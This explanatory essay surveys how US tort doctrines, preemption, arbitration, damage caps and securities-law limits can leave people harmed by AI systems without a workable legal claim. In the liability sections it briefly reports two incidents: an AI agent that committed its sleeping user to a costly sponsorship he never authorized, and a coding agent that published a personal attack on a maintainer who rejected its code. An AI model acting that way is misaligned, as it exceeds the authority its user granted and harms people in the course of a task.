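# How immunities, preemption and arbitration can leave AI harms without a legal claim

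## What an injured person must prove and what can stop the claim

In the United States, someone harmed by another person's wrongdoing usually seeks money under tort law, the body of rules on wrongful injury. Most tort law is state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed most of it. Its purposes are to compensate injured people, deter dangerous conduct and sometimes punish it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Legislatures and courts have also made rules that stop some suits early, whatever the defendant did. Most of these rules were made before anyone sold AI chatbots or AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), but they now apply to suits over harm those systems cause.

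### The elements of negligence

Injured people most often sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person suing, ordinarily has to prove duty, breach, damage and causation.

The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care. A motorist owes one to pedestrians and other drivers, and a doctor owes patients a stricter one based on the standards of the medical profession. The defendant must have breached the duty, for instance by looking at a phone while driving. The plaintiff must have suffered damage that the law recognizes, usually bodily injury or harm to property. Finally, the breach must have caused the damage, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. The link between the two must also be direct enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. Lawyers call this second test proximate cause, and it typically limits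 liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even people who have no contract with it, according to a Lawfare analysis of AI developers' exposure. A pedestrian who has never opened an account with a robotaxi firm can therefore still sue it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The main alternative is product liability, under which a seller can have to pay damages for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The defect can be a flaw in the design of a whole product line, called a design defect. But no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and for a service the plaintiff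 has to prove negligence.

AI makes causation especially hard to prove. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce in reply to a new question, and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will choose. If nobody could foresee how the harm came about, proximate cause is hard to show. Some scholars answer that courts can ask whether that general kind of failure was foreseeable, which is much easier to prove. Yao agrees but thinks this establishes only that somebody owed a duty, not how to divide the fault.

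### Who can be sued

The developer builds the AI model or system, the deployer offers it to users or uses it to make decisions, and the user gives it instructions. One company may be both developer and deployer, and any of the three may have contributed to the harm.

Yao discusses an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman told the organizers he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His instructions to arrange access did not cover buying a sponsorship. Yao proposes that courts read the log of the interaction to find where the agent left the task the user had authorized, and assign liability from there.

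Employers are liable for torts that their employees commit in the course of their work. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) extends this reasoning to businesses that use AI agents, which might be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. Suppliers can also become defendants. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot that plays fictional characters, a federal court allowed product-liability claims against both the chatbot's developer and Google, whose language model the chatbot allegedly used (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence in Health*, 2026). Under a California law known as AB 316, nobody who developed, modified or used an AI system can escape liability just by pleading that the system acted autonomously.

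### Losing on fault and being barred

If the plaintiff cannot prove breach, the defendant wins because a court or jury has examined the defendant's conduct and has not found it careless. A barrier is a rule that ends or disables a claim without deciding whether the defendant was at fault. Judges often apply barriers at the start of a case, on a motion to dismiss, when they assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether the law allows a claim on those facts.

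A legal barrier can also defeat a claim after the injured person has won in court. John Durnell sued Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, in 2019, claiming that two decades of exposure had led to his cancer. A Missouri trial court awarded him $1.25 million and a state appeals court affirmed, News From The States reported. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. It held that state courts cannot make a pesticide manufacturer pay for failing to warn if the manufacturer used the label that the Environmental Protection Agency had approved, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). The decision depended on whose rules govern the label, so the justices did not have to decide whether Roundup causes cancer.

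Durnell lost to preemption, which has several forms and gets its own treatment below. There are four other barriers.

Immunity protects certain defendants from liability for certain acts. Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, is the best-known example online. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others provide. A legislature can also make immunity conditional. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes it as a "carrot" for AI companies that accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure.

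Some statutes impose duties but give victims no private right of action, so only the government can sue over a violation. Examples include the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and Texas's AI statute, which among other things forbids the production of certain sexually explicit material. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas statute, with penalties of up to $200,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. California's law on companion chatbots, by contrast, lets users sue over certain injuries. A victim who cannot sue under a statute may still have an ordinary negligence claim on the same facts, if nothing else bars it.

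A customer who accepts a company's terms may be agreeing to an arbitration clause, which sends any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The arbitrator can still decide who was at fault, so the claim formally survives. But the same terms often contain a class waiver, by which the customer gives up the right to join a class action. Someone who has lost $20 must then bring a separate proceeding to recover it, and very few people will.

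The remaining barrier is the type of loss. Negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss (the economic-loss rule), and it compensates purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls the result for AI a "remedial black-hole". He imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a consumer, and another whose chatbot holds sexualized conversations with a child and causes severe distress. Under present negligence doctrine, neither developer owed a duty of care, so the victim would lose even with proof of carelessness. Formally, the plaintiff has failed on an element of the claim, but this still acts as a barrier because the court never considers what the developer did.

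### The kinds of preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Because most tort law is state law, preemption can remove an injury claim altogether. Its source is the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, set out the kinds that the Supreme Court recognizes:

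- Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation states outright that it displaces state law.
- Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state rules; nuclear safety is one such field.
- Conflict preemption occurs when nobody can comply with both state and federal law (impossibility preemption) or when state law would obstruct what Congress set out to achieve (obstacle preemption).

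These categories are less clear-cut in practice. The Court has found it "impossible" to comply with both state and federal law even where a company could have asked the federal government for permission to follow state law, or could have stopped selling the product. Many federal statutes contain a savings clause, which preserves some state laws or claims, and courts disagree about how much it preserves. A claim that falls outside an express preemption clause may still fail because of implied preemption. The Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but it has decided other cases without mentioning this presumption.

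### What counts as a liability gap

A liability gap exists when ordinary law would let a victim sue over a harm, but legal barriers leave no workable claim, even though no court has judged the conduct acceptable. "Ordinary law" means the law as it would apply without those barriers. A claim can exist and still be unworkable, as with the $20 loss, where almost nobody could afford to use the right. A consumer defrauded by a human salesman can sue him, and often his employer too. There is a liability gap if an AI sales agent commits the same fraud and the victim can sue nobody.

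Some victims go uncompensated because of a deliberate legal choice, wise or not, rather than a gap in the law. For example, a driver who takes every reasonable precaution and still hits a cyclist owes nothing in negligence. Many courts have also refused to impose strict liability for ideas or expression in software, out of concern for free speech.

Statutes are harder to classify. Justice Jackson, dissenting in Durnell's case, objected that the majority had put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection and left him "without a remedy". A defender of the ruling could reply that Congress accepted the consequences when it chose uniform labels, but deciding who writes the label does not obviously mean deciding that people with cancer should bear the loss. It seems fair to call an outcome deliberate only where lawmakers weighed that kind of loss and left it with the victim, and people will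 disagree about whether they did so in many statutes.

A good claim against a defendant who cannot pay is a separate problem. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had written and published a personal attack after its code was rejected, another of the incidents Yao analyzes. If a court held the agent's operator liable for defamation but the operator had no money, the maintainer would have a valid judgment and no way to collect it. Removing a legal barrier to the claim would not solve that problem, though compulsory insurance might help.

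Writers on AI also use similar phrases for difficulties of proof. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a "responsibility gap" when a highly autonomous system causes harm but cannot itself be liable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) uses "structural liability gap" for the disadvantages victims face in proving a case when the system is opaque and many firms contributed to it. Sources disagree about how serious these difficulties are. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing law needs only adaptation, with manufacturers answering for defects and users for careless use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is less confident, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice and companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Better access to company records would help a plaintiff who lacks proof, but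 a plaintiff who faces a barrier such as immunity or preemption could still lose even with every record.

### Why barriers combine

Lawyers respond to a barrier by rewording the claim, but the new version may face another barrier. Kristin DiCroce, for example, alleged that the makers of Lactaid, a lactase tablet, had misled her by labeling it a supplement. She argued that lactose intolerance is a disease under federal rules and that a supplement sold to treat a disease is legally a drug. She said she had overpaid by at least 11 cents a tablet. The federal food and drug act gave her no right to sue, so she sued under Massachusetts consumer law.

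In *DiCroce v. McNeil Nutritionals, LLC*, Judge Gelpí (2023) explained for the federal appeals court in Boston why the claim failed. The conduct must violate the federal act, because states may not demand more of a food label than federal law does. State law must also forbid the conduct even if the federal act did not exist, because otherwise the plaintiff is using state law to enforce the federal act. DiCroce's claim failed the second requirement. The trial judge had dismissed her case because he found that no reasonable consumer could be deceived by the labels, which is a judgment about the conduct. The appeals court instead upheld the dismissal on preemption grounds, without deciding whether the label broke federal rules.

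Courts disagree on how narrow this opening is. In *Bubak v. Golo, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim over a dietary supplement, though it had earlier let one over baby food proceed because, it said, the violation was plain. Judge Callahan, concurring in *Bubak*, found no basis in the statute for that distinction. In 2025, the Fifth Circuit allowed a suit between drug companies under state laws that mirror the federal act. The law firm Foley & Lardner contrasts that ruling with *DiCroce* in *FDCA*.

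How plaintiffs frame their claims already affects which ones survive in suits over AI. Patients have sued private Medicare Advantage insurers for allegedly letting an unreliable AI model, instead of doctors, decide what care to cover. The Congressional Research Service reports that two federal trial courts held that the Medicare statute preempted the patients' consumer-protection claims but not their breach-of-contract claims. In consumer software, however, the contract that supports a claim may also require arbitration. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases also choose between challenging the chatbot's words and challenging its design. The *Garcia* court dismissed the parts of the product-liability claim based on the chatbot's expressions but kept those based on design choices such as the lack of age checks.

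Courts and Congress built these barriers separately. In 1963 the California Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and later decisions and statutes cut that liability back. Starting in 1975, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed suits by investors, and in 1998 Congress barred most state-law class actions alleging deception over nationally traded securities. The Federal Arbitration Act dates from 1925, but its expansion into everyday consumer disputes began in 1984, when the Supreme Court applied it in state courts. In 1992 the Court held that federal law on cigarette labels displaced some injury claims by smokers. Congress enacted Section 230 in 1996.

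## 1963 to 1998: product liability grows, then is limited

### Strict liability replaces the warranty claim

In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a defective product could usually sue only the person who had sold it to him. New York's highest court dropped that requirement for negligence claims in 1916, in a case against the car maker Buick (Sharkey, 2024, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). An injured driver could then sue the manufacturer directly, but he had to prove carelessness inside a factory he had never seen. He could instead sue for breach of warranty, a broken promise about the product, but warranty law had rules that suited merchants.

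William Greenman faced one of those rules. For Christmas in 1955 his wife gave him a Shopsmith, a power tool that worked as a saw, a drill and a lathe. He was later using it to make a chalice when the piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer. The manufacturer objected that he had taken too long, about ten and a half months, to give the notice California's sales statute required.

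In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, Justice Traynor (1963), writing for the California Supreme Court, rejected the objection and held that the notice rule did not apply between a consumer and a manufacturer who had never dealt with each other. He also held that a manufacturer that sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects is strictly liable if a defect injures someone. Traynor wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries because the people they injure are "powerless to protect themselves". Strict liability therefore began as a way around a barrier to recovery, since Greenman's case might otherwise have depended on how soon after his head injury he wrote to the manufacturer.

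In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, put a similar rule into section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A restatement summarizes the law and binds nobody until a court adopts it. Most courts adopted this one quickly, and by 1976 strict liability for defective products was the law in 41 states. Section 402A makes the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product liable even if the seller took all possible care. It covers physical harm to people and their property, but not financial loss or emotional distress alone.

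### Two tests for a defective design

The case for strict liability was strongest when a single item was made incorrectly, such as a Coca-Cola bottle with a hairline crack. The manufacturer was in the best position to test its bottles, and it could spread the cost of injuries through insurance or prices. A court could also tell that the bottle was defective by comparing it with the others. But plaintiffs increasingly complained about designs, and when every item matches the blueprint, comparing them can't show whether the design is defective. Courts came to use two tests for design defects.

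Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works for a lathe that throws wood at its user but less well for an airbag, because few drivers have a definite idea of how an airbag should behave in a particular kind of crash. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits.

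The Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, kept liability without fault for manufacturing errors but applied a demanding form of the risk-utility test to designs. The plaintiff ordinarily has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Sharkey reports that most courts now use some version of the risk-utility test for designs, but few have adopted the full alternative-design requirement.

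The tests can give different results for Greenman's lathe. His experts testified that the set screws were too weak to hold the machine together under normal vibration, and that better fastenings existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company sells 10,000 machines, that the weak screws will cause four serious injuries, and that a better fastening would prevent three of them. At $65,000 an injury, the better fastening avoids $195,000 of harm, or $19.50 per machine. If it costs $3 per machine, leaving it out makes the design defective. If it costs $25, it costs more than the harm it would prevent, and the design passes. A jury applying the consumer-expectation test could still find for Greenman at either price, because buyers don't expect wood to fly out of a lathe.

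Comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it avoids is also a common test for negligence, so by 1998 "strict" liability in design cases had moved a long way back toward fault. Strict liability still gives plaintiffs some advantage, because the jury judges the product and plaintiffs need not prove what the company knew or how its engineers behaved.

Some alternative software designs are easy to describe, such as a confirmation step before an AI agent spends more than $500. It would be much harder to show that a different training run would have prevented one false answer without producing others.

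### What counts as a product

Section 19 of the 1998 restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, qualify if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Services do not qualify. Software on a disk fits this definition fairly well, but a program that runs on its developer's servers and changes every week looks more like a service.

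In the leading case on liability for information, Sneed (1991), *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, which came from a British publisher, according to LexPlug's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a case summary. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in a book is not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check its accuracy, so the readers had neither a strict-liability claim nor a negligence claim against Putnam.

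The court did not extend this to everything that conveys information. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that such a chart is a technical tool, like a compass. It added that software that fails to produce its intended result might be another example. Both sides in a software case can cite this opinion, because a program that gives bad advice resembles the mushroom guide and one that miscalculates a dose resembles the chart. Many AI systems both give advice and perform calculations, which is why courts have had trouble with chatbots.

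Sharkey thinks courts should stop relying on tangibility. She would let a claim proceed if it concerns something that exposes society to grave, widespread harm, and she thinks AI qualifies because of its scale. This fits her history, in which courts changed the rules for cars and then for mass-produced goods. But a judge would have to assess how dangerous a technology is before hearing any evidence about it.

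### Financial loss and emotional harm

The economic-loss rule got its best-known statement in a case about oil tankers. Four companies had chartered supertankers worth $125 million each, with turbines made by Delaval. Parts of the turbines disintegrated, and on one ship a valve had been installed backwards. Nobody was hurt and nothing else was damaged, but the companies sought more than $8 million for repairs and lost income.

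Blackmun (1986), in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.*, wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that a commercial buyer has no tort claim, in negligence or strict liability, when a product damages only itself. Warranty law already covers the buyer's complaint that it did not get what it paid for. If product liability grew too far, he warned, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort". The Court made no exception for near misses, though one appeals judge would have done so because a tanker had met a severe storm in the Gulf of Alaska without full power. The decision governs only maritime cases, but most states already followed a similar rule, which the California Supreme Court had adopted in 1965, two years after *Greenman*.

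Cozen O'Connor's *The Economic Loss Doctrine* gives the example of a new dump truck whose brakes fail. The truck rolls into a guardrail and spends three weeks being repaired. The owner generally cannot recover the lost profits in tort. The result changes if the product damages "other property", and courts have had to decide what that includes. In *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J.M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that equipment an owner had added to a fishing boat before reselling it was other property, so the next owner could recover for its loss.

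Courts have not settled whether customer data destroyed by software counts as other property. If an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, no property is damaged. The customer then has only a claim under the contract, which the software company wrote and which usually limits how much the company must pay.

A single suit can also fail under both the financial-loss and information limits. In *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff sued over the contents of auto-repair books. His strict-liability claim failed because he had lost only money, and his negligence claim failed under *Winter*.

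Courts ordinarily let a plaintiff recover for distress that comes with a physical injury, such as a broken wrist, but usually not for the same distress alone. They restrict claims for distress alone mainly because distress is easy to fake and one careless act can upset a great many people. The exceptions vary by state. Many states allow a claim by someone who was in immediate physical danger or who saw a close relative suffer an injury. Some also allow a claim where the defendant took on a task especially likely to cause distress if done badly, such as handling a corpse.

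### Makers of components

Most products contain parts from several companies. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held that strict liability covers defects "regardless of their source", so the maker of a finished car cannot avoid liability by blaming a supplier. Under the 1998 restatement, the supplier is liable only if either the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the product and this made the product's design defective.

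This matters for developers who license a general AI model to other businesses. If a toy company puts the model into a talking doll and the doll tells a child to do something dangerous, the developer will say that its model was sound and the doll was a bad use of it. Sharkey thinks developers could still be liable. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that manufacturers of bare-metal turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that, by analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to add safeguards once it learns that people are retraining it to produce sexual images of children.

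*DeVries* is weaker support than this suggests. It was a maritime case about warnings. The Court limited the duty to warn to products that require the dangerous part, but an image generator can work without abusive training material.

### What the tort-reform statutes changed

Plaintiffs filed 2,393 product-liability suits in federal court in 1975 and 13,408 in 1989. Many businesses blamed such suits when liability insurance became scarce in the mid-1980s. State legislatures had begun limiting medical-malpractice awards in the 1970s, and over the next three decades many extended limits to injury suits in general. Researchers still disagree about how these limits affected safety, but their effect on individual awards is easy to calculate.

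Damage caps usually apply to noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain, distress and other nonfinancial losses. California set a limit of $250,000 for malpractice cases in 1975 and did not raise it until 2022. Ohio's cap, in force since 2005, covers most injury suits. It allows the larger of $250,000 or three times the economic loss, up to $350,000 per plaintiff, and exempts certain permanent physical injuries but no psychological injuries, however severe. In 2022 the Ohio Supreme Court held the cap unconstitutional as applied to a woman with severe, permanent psychological injuries from childhood sexual abuse. Courts in several other states, including Illinois and Georgia, have struck down caps altogether.

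Legislatures also cut back joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several defendants at fault. Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Some states have rules between the two. California voters decided in 1986 to keep defendants jointly liable for economic losses but not noneconomic ones. In Texas, a defendant generally has to be more than 50 percent responsible before it can owe the whole award.

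Suppose an AI-controlled delivery robot hits a pedestrian. A jury awards her $800,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $2.2 million for pain and suffering. It finds the robot's developer 30 percent at fault and the delivery company, which is bankrupt, 70 percent at fault. The state caps noneconomic damages at $500,000, which reduces the total award from $3 million to $1.3 million. The developer owes 30 percent of that, or $390,000.

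| What the pedestrian collects | No cap | $500,000 cap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Joint and several liability | $3,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Several-only liability | $900,000 | $390,000 |

She ends up with 13 percent of what the jury thought she had lost. If a court instead divides the fault first and then applies the cap to the developer's share alone, the developer owes $740,000. A cap reduces awards most for people with low earnings, such as children and retirees, because little of their loss is economic. She still has to pay her lawyer and the engineers who testified about the robot's design, so some lawyers would turn down a case like hers.

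Statutes of repose bar claims a fixed number of years after a product's sale, whether or not anyone has been hurt by then. Texas allows 15 years for most products. In 1994 Congress set an 18-year limit for small aircraft, after manufacturers said lawsuits over old planes were ruining them. Few AI products are old enough for this to matter, and it is unclear how these statutes would apply to them. A hosted program may never have been sold, and an update might or might not restart the period.

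Some states also protect manufacturers that comply with regulation. Compliance with a safety standard is usually evidence that a design is safe, but not conclusive evidence, a rule the 1998 restatement repeats. Texas goes further and presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if it met a mandatory federal standard covering the risk, though the plaintiff can rebut this. Michigan went furthest, barring most suits over drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration from 1996 until 2024. AI developers can seldom use such defenses today because few mandatory federal safety standards apply to their models.

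### Gambling apps and the old limits

In December 2025 a federal judge in New York applied several of these limits to a phone app. The plaintiffs in *De Leon v. DraftKings* said the sports-betting company had drawn them into addiction. One became suicidal and lost his home and family, according to *Southern District of New York rejects addiction and consumer fraud claims*, an account by the law firm Kilpatrick. Another lost more than $100,000 in one day, nearly five times his yearly earnings. The company assigned some heavy bettors "VIP hosts", employees who sent them personal messages and offers. After one plaintiff told his host he was behind on his bills, the host texted him another deposit promotion.

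Judge Denise Cote dismissed the product-liability claims against DraftKings because the plaintiffs had not alleged a physical injury. She accepted that mental illness and distress can be "real and severe", but New York allows recovery for emotional suffering alone in only three narrow situations, and none applied. She also held that an online betting service is not a physical product. Neither ruling required her to decide whether DraftKings had designed its app responsibly.

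The deception claims failed for a different reason. Cote did look at the company's conduct, and found that the app disclosed the full terms of its promotions. New York's consumer-protection law did not cover the hosts' messages because they were personal, not addressed to consumers at large. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2025), in *Reasonable consumers read promotion terms on a gambling app, court rules*, disagrees with much of this and calls the reasoning about personal messages "very promising" for companies hoping to avoid liability for what their AI produces. An AI system can write a different message to every customer, so a law that covers only uniform messages would not cover most of what it does.

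Courts elsewhere have split. In March 2026 Judge Joseph Leeson dismissed nearly all of a similar suit in Pennsylvania, *Macek v. DraftKings*; Loevy & Loevy's *Notice of Appeal* (2026) includes his opinion. The plaintiffs had compared the app to electricity, which Pennsylvania courts treat as a product once it passes through the customer's meter. Leeson answered that nobody can confine or consume an app. He also found that DraftKings had no duty to protect its customers from addiction. One plaintiff, Matthew Harner, also faced an immunity. He had put himself on the state's casino exclusion list in 2022 but could still open betting accounts. A Pennsylvania statute protects licensed gambling companies from suits by people on such lists, even when the company lets them play.

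Judge Robert Gettleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled the other way in November 2025 and allowed product claims over the DraftKings interface. The company asked for an immediate appeal on whether an app can be a product. Gettleman refused in *Beyer v. DraftKings, Inc.* (2026), reasoning that a win for the company would end only the two strict-liability claims. The other two claims were for negligence, which also covers services. On this view, calling software a service makes the plaintiff's case harder but doesn't end it. A negligence claim still requires that the company owed a duty of care, however, and Leeson had found none.

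Bettors continue to sue on the theory that betting apps are defective products. The betting companies reply that they sell no product because the app is free, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July. In November 2026, three New Orleans bettors filed a proposed class action calling the DraftKings and FanDuel apps defective products, according to *FanDuel and DraftKings Sued in Louisiana Over Betting App Design* (Tupikova, 2026). An ordinary negligence suit would have faced a 2012 Louisiana appeals court ruling that a casino has no duty to identify compulsive gamblers.

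## 1975 to 2026: federal law narrows suits by investors

Someone who loses money because of a deliberate lie can usually sue for fraud despite the economic-loss rule. Investors also have a federal fraud claim under Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in 1942. The rule forbids deception "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". It does not mention private suits, but in 1946 a federal judge in Pennsylvania inferred a private right to sue from its purpose, and other courts followed him. The Supreme Court, Congress and the SEC have since made that right harder to use. These limits affect only suits over financial loss, not suits over bodily injury.

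### Investors who keep their shares

In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only people who bought or sold a security can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5. An antitrust decree had required Blue Chip, a trading-stamp company, to offer shares to retailers that had used its stamps. Manor, one of those retailers, did not buy all the shares it was offered. It later alleged that the prospectus had made the business look worse than it was, so that retailers would decline and the company could sell the shares to the public for more. The ruling barred Manor's claim over the shares it never bought. It also barred claims by holders, people who keep shares they already own because somebody has hidden bad news from them.

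The Court openly based this rule on policy. It reasoned that even a weak securities suit can disrupt a business enough to make settling worthwhile, and that someone who did nothing can always say afterwards that he would have bought or sold. The Court added in a footnote that the excluded investors still had remedies under state law.

Twenty years later, lawmakers raised similar worries in their report on the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. They complained of nuisance suits, of lawyers who went after rich defendants and manipulated their own clients, and of settlements that amounted to extortion. The act made class actions harder to bring under federal securities law, so some lawyers began filing them under state law, which had been rare. In 1998 Congress passed the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA) so that companies with nationally traded shares would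 not face different rules in different states. SLUSA bars most state-law class actions alleging deception over such shares.

Both rules limited how Shadi Dabit, a former Merrill Lynch broker, could sue the firm. In 2002 New York's attorney general investigated whether the firm's analysts had slanted their research to please its investment-banking clients. Dabit sued under Oklahoma law on behalf of the firm's brokers, saying the research had led them and their customers to keep overpriced stocks until the truth came out and prices collapsed. His first complaint covered brokers who had bought the stocks. After the trial judge objected, he rewrote it to cover brokers who "owned and continued to own" them, hoping to avoid SLUSA.

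In *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Inc. v. Dabit* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Dabit without dissent. Justice Stevens explained that *Blue Chip* had limited who may sue under Rule 10b-5, but had not defined what counts as fraud "in connection with" a purchase or sale. Investors who were deceived into holding their securities therefore cannot sue under Rule 10b-5, and SLUSA also bars them from bringing a class action over the fraud under state law.

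| Why the investor lost money | Federal class action | State-law class action | Individual state-law suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or sold because of the deception | Available | Usually barred by SLUSA | Available |
| Kept shares because of the deception | Barred by *Blue Chip* | Usually barred by SLUSA | Available in some states |

Suppose a listed company hides the failure of its main AI product. When the share price falls from $50 to $20, a holder with 200 shares loses $6,000. Proving how much of the fall the deception caused would require an economist, who may charge more than $6,000. If 40,000 holders each lost the same amount, their losses would total $240 million. A group of 50 could sue together, but their combined losses would be only $300,000.

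Whether Congress chose this result is debatable. Stevens inferred it from the statute's wording and general purpose. Because the Court had considered holders' suits especially prone to abuse, he reasoned, it would have been odd for Congress to exempt them. Dabit pointed to the footnote in *Blue Chip* about state remedies, but Stevens replied that Congress's intent in 1998 was what mattered. He also noted that Dabit and his supporters could find only one earlier class action that had asserted holders' claims under state law, so SLUSA took away a remedy that hardly anyone had used. Another weakness of holders' claims is that if the company had told the truth sooner, the price would have fallen sooner, and many holders would have lost the money anyway.

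### What SLUSA bars

SLUSA bars a private suit that meets all five parts of a test:

1. The suit is a "covered class action". This includes a suit for damages on behalf of more than 50 people, a set of suits that a court combines for more than 50 people, and a suit in which named plaintiffs represent unnamed people in the same position.
2. The claim rests on state law, whether a statute or judge-made law. Federal claims are unaffected.
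3. The plaintiffs allege a misstatement or omission of a material fact, or a manipulative or deceptive device. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.
4. The deception was "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security. Under *Dabit*, it is enough that the fraud coincided with a transaction, even someone else's.
5. The security is a "covered security", mainly one listed on a national exchange or issued by a mutual fund. Shares in a private AI startup do not qualify, so its investors can still bring a class action under state law.

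The Supreme Court limited the fourth part in *Chadbourne & Parke LLP v. Troice* (2014). The financier Allen Stanford had run a Ponzi scheme by selling certificates of deposit in his own bank, telling buyers that the bank held safe, easily sold investments. The certificates were not covered securities, but the law firms and other defendants argued that SLUSA applied because the bank claimed to own securities that were. The Court rejected this argument because the deception must be material to a decision by someone other than the fraudster to buy or sell a covered security, and Stanford's customers had decided only to buy certificates.

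SLUSA exempts some class actions under the law of the state where the company is incorporated, suits by state pension plans, and derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. State agencies can still enforce their states' laws.

Courts call SLUSA's effect preclusion because the statute does not replace state law with federal law. The state claim still exists and a person suing alone can bring it, though this makes little practical difference to someone who has lost $6,000. Stevens used "pre-empt" throughout *Dabit* but conceded that SLUSA "does not actually pre-empt any state cause of action". Later in 2006, in *Kircher v. Putnam Funds Trust*, the Court explained why preclusion was the better word.

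### Automated investment advice

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids investment advisers from defrauding their clients. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors, Inc. v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that clients cannot sue for damages under the act. A client can ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and return the fees, but cannot recover what the investments lost. If an adviser charges $500 a year and its bad advice costs the client $20,000, the client can recover at most the fees under the act. Clients seeking more than that often sue under state law, especially for breach of the fiduciary duty that requires advisers to put clients' interests first. If they sue as a class, the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA) can block their claims.

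This happened to clients of a robo-adviser, a program that selects and manages investments automatically. In *Barbiero et al. v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2021), Lauren Barbiero and two other clients accused Schwab of self-dealing in its Intelligent Portfolios program, which managed about $54 billion. They said Schwab kept too much of their money in cash, costing investors as much as $500 million in market gains, according to InvestmentNews' *Judge tosses class-action complaint against Schwab robo-adviser* (2022). A federal trial judge in California dismissed the suit.

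The Ninth Circuit affirmed in June 2023, in a short opinion that does not bind later courts. The clients had called the cash an "undeclared fee", and the judges concluded that deception was the essence of the complaint, even though some of the claims did not require proof of it. The clients also argued that their complaint about cash did not concern covered securities. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a client who complains of too much cash is complaining that the program should have traded securities differently. They found it irrelevant that Schwab placed the trades, because the clients had control over its decisions.

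Neither court decided whether Schwab had treated its clients fairly. SLUSA does not restrict the SEC, which had separately charged Schwab with misleading robo-adviser clients about the cost of holding so much cash. Schwab agreed in June 2022 to pay $187 million to settle those charges. The money was for the affected clients, but the SEC decided whether to bring the case and how much to accept.

The Ninth Circuit had reached a different result in *Anderson v. Edward D. Jones & Co.* (2021), where clients of a conventional firm said it had moved them into unsuitable fee-based accounts. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Not So Fast* (2021) explains that SLUSA did not apply because the court found nothing to suggest that the alleged omissions had influenced decisions to buy or sell securities. Clients of a robo-adviser could use the same argument in complaints about account type or fees.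 It is less likely to help with complaints about what the program bought, since choosing investments is most of what a robo-adviser does.

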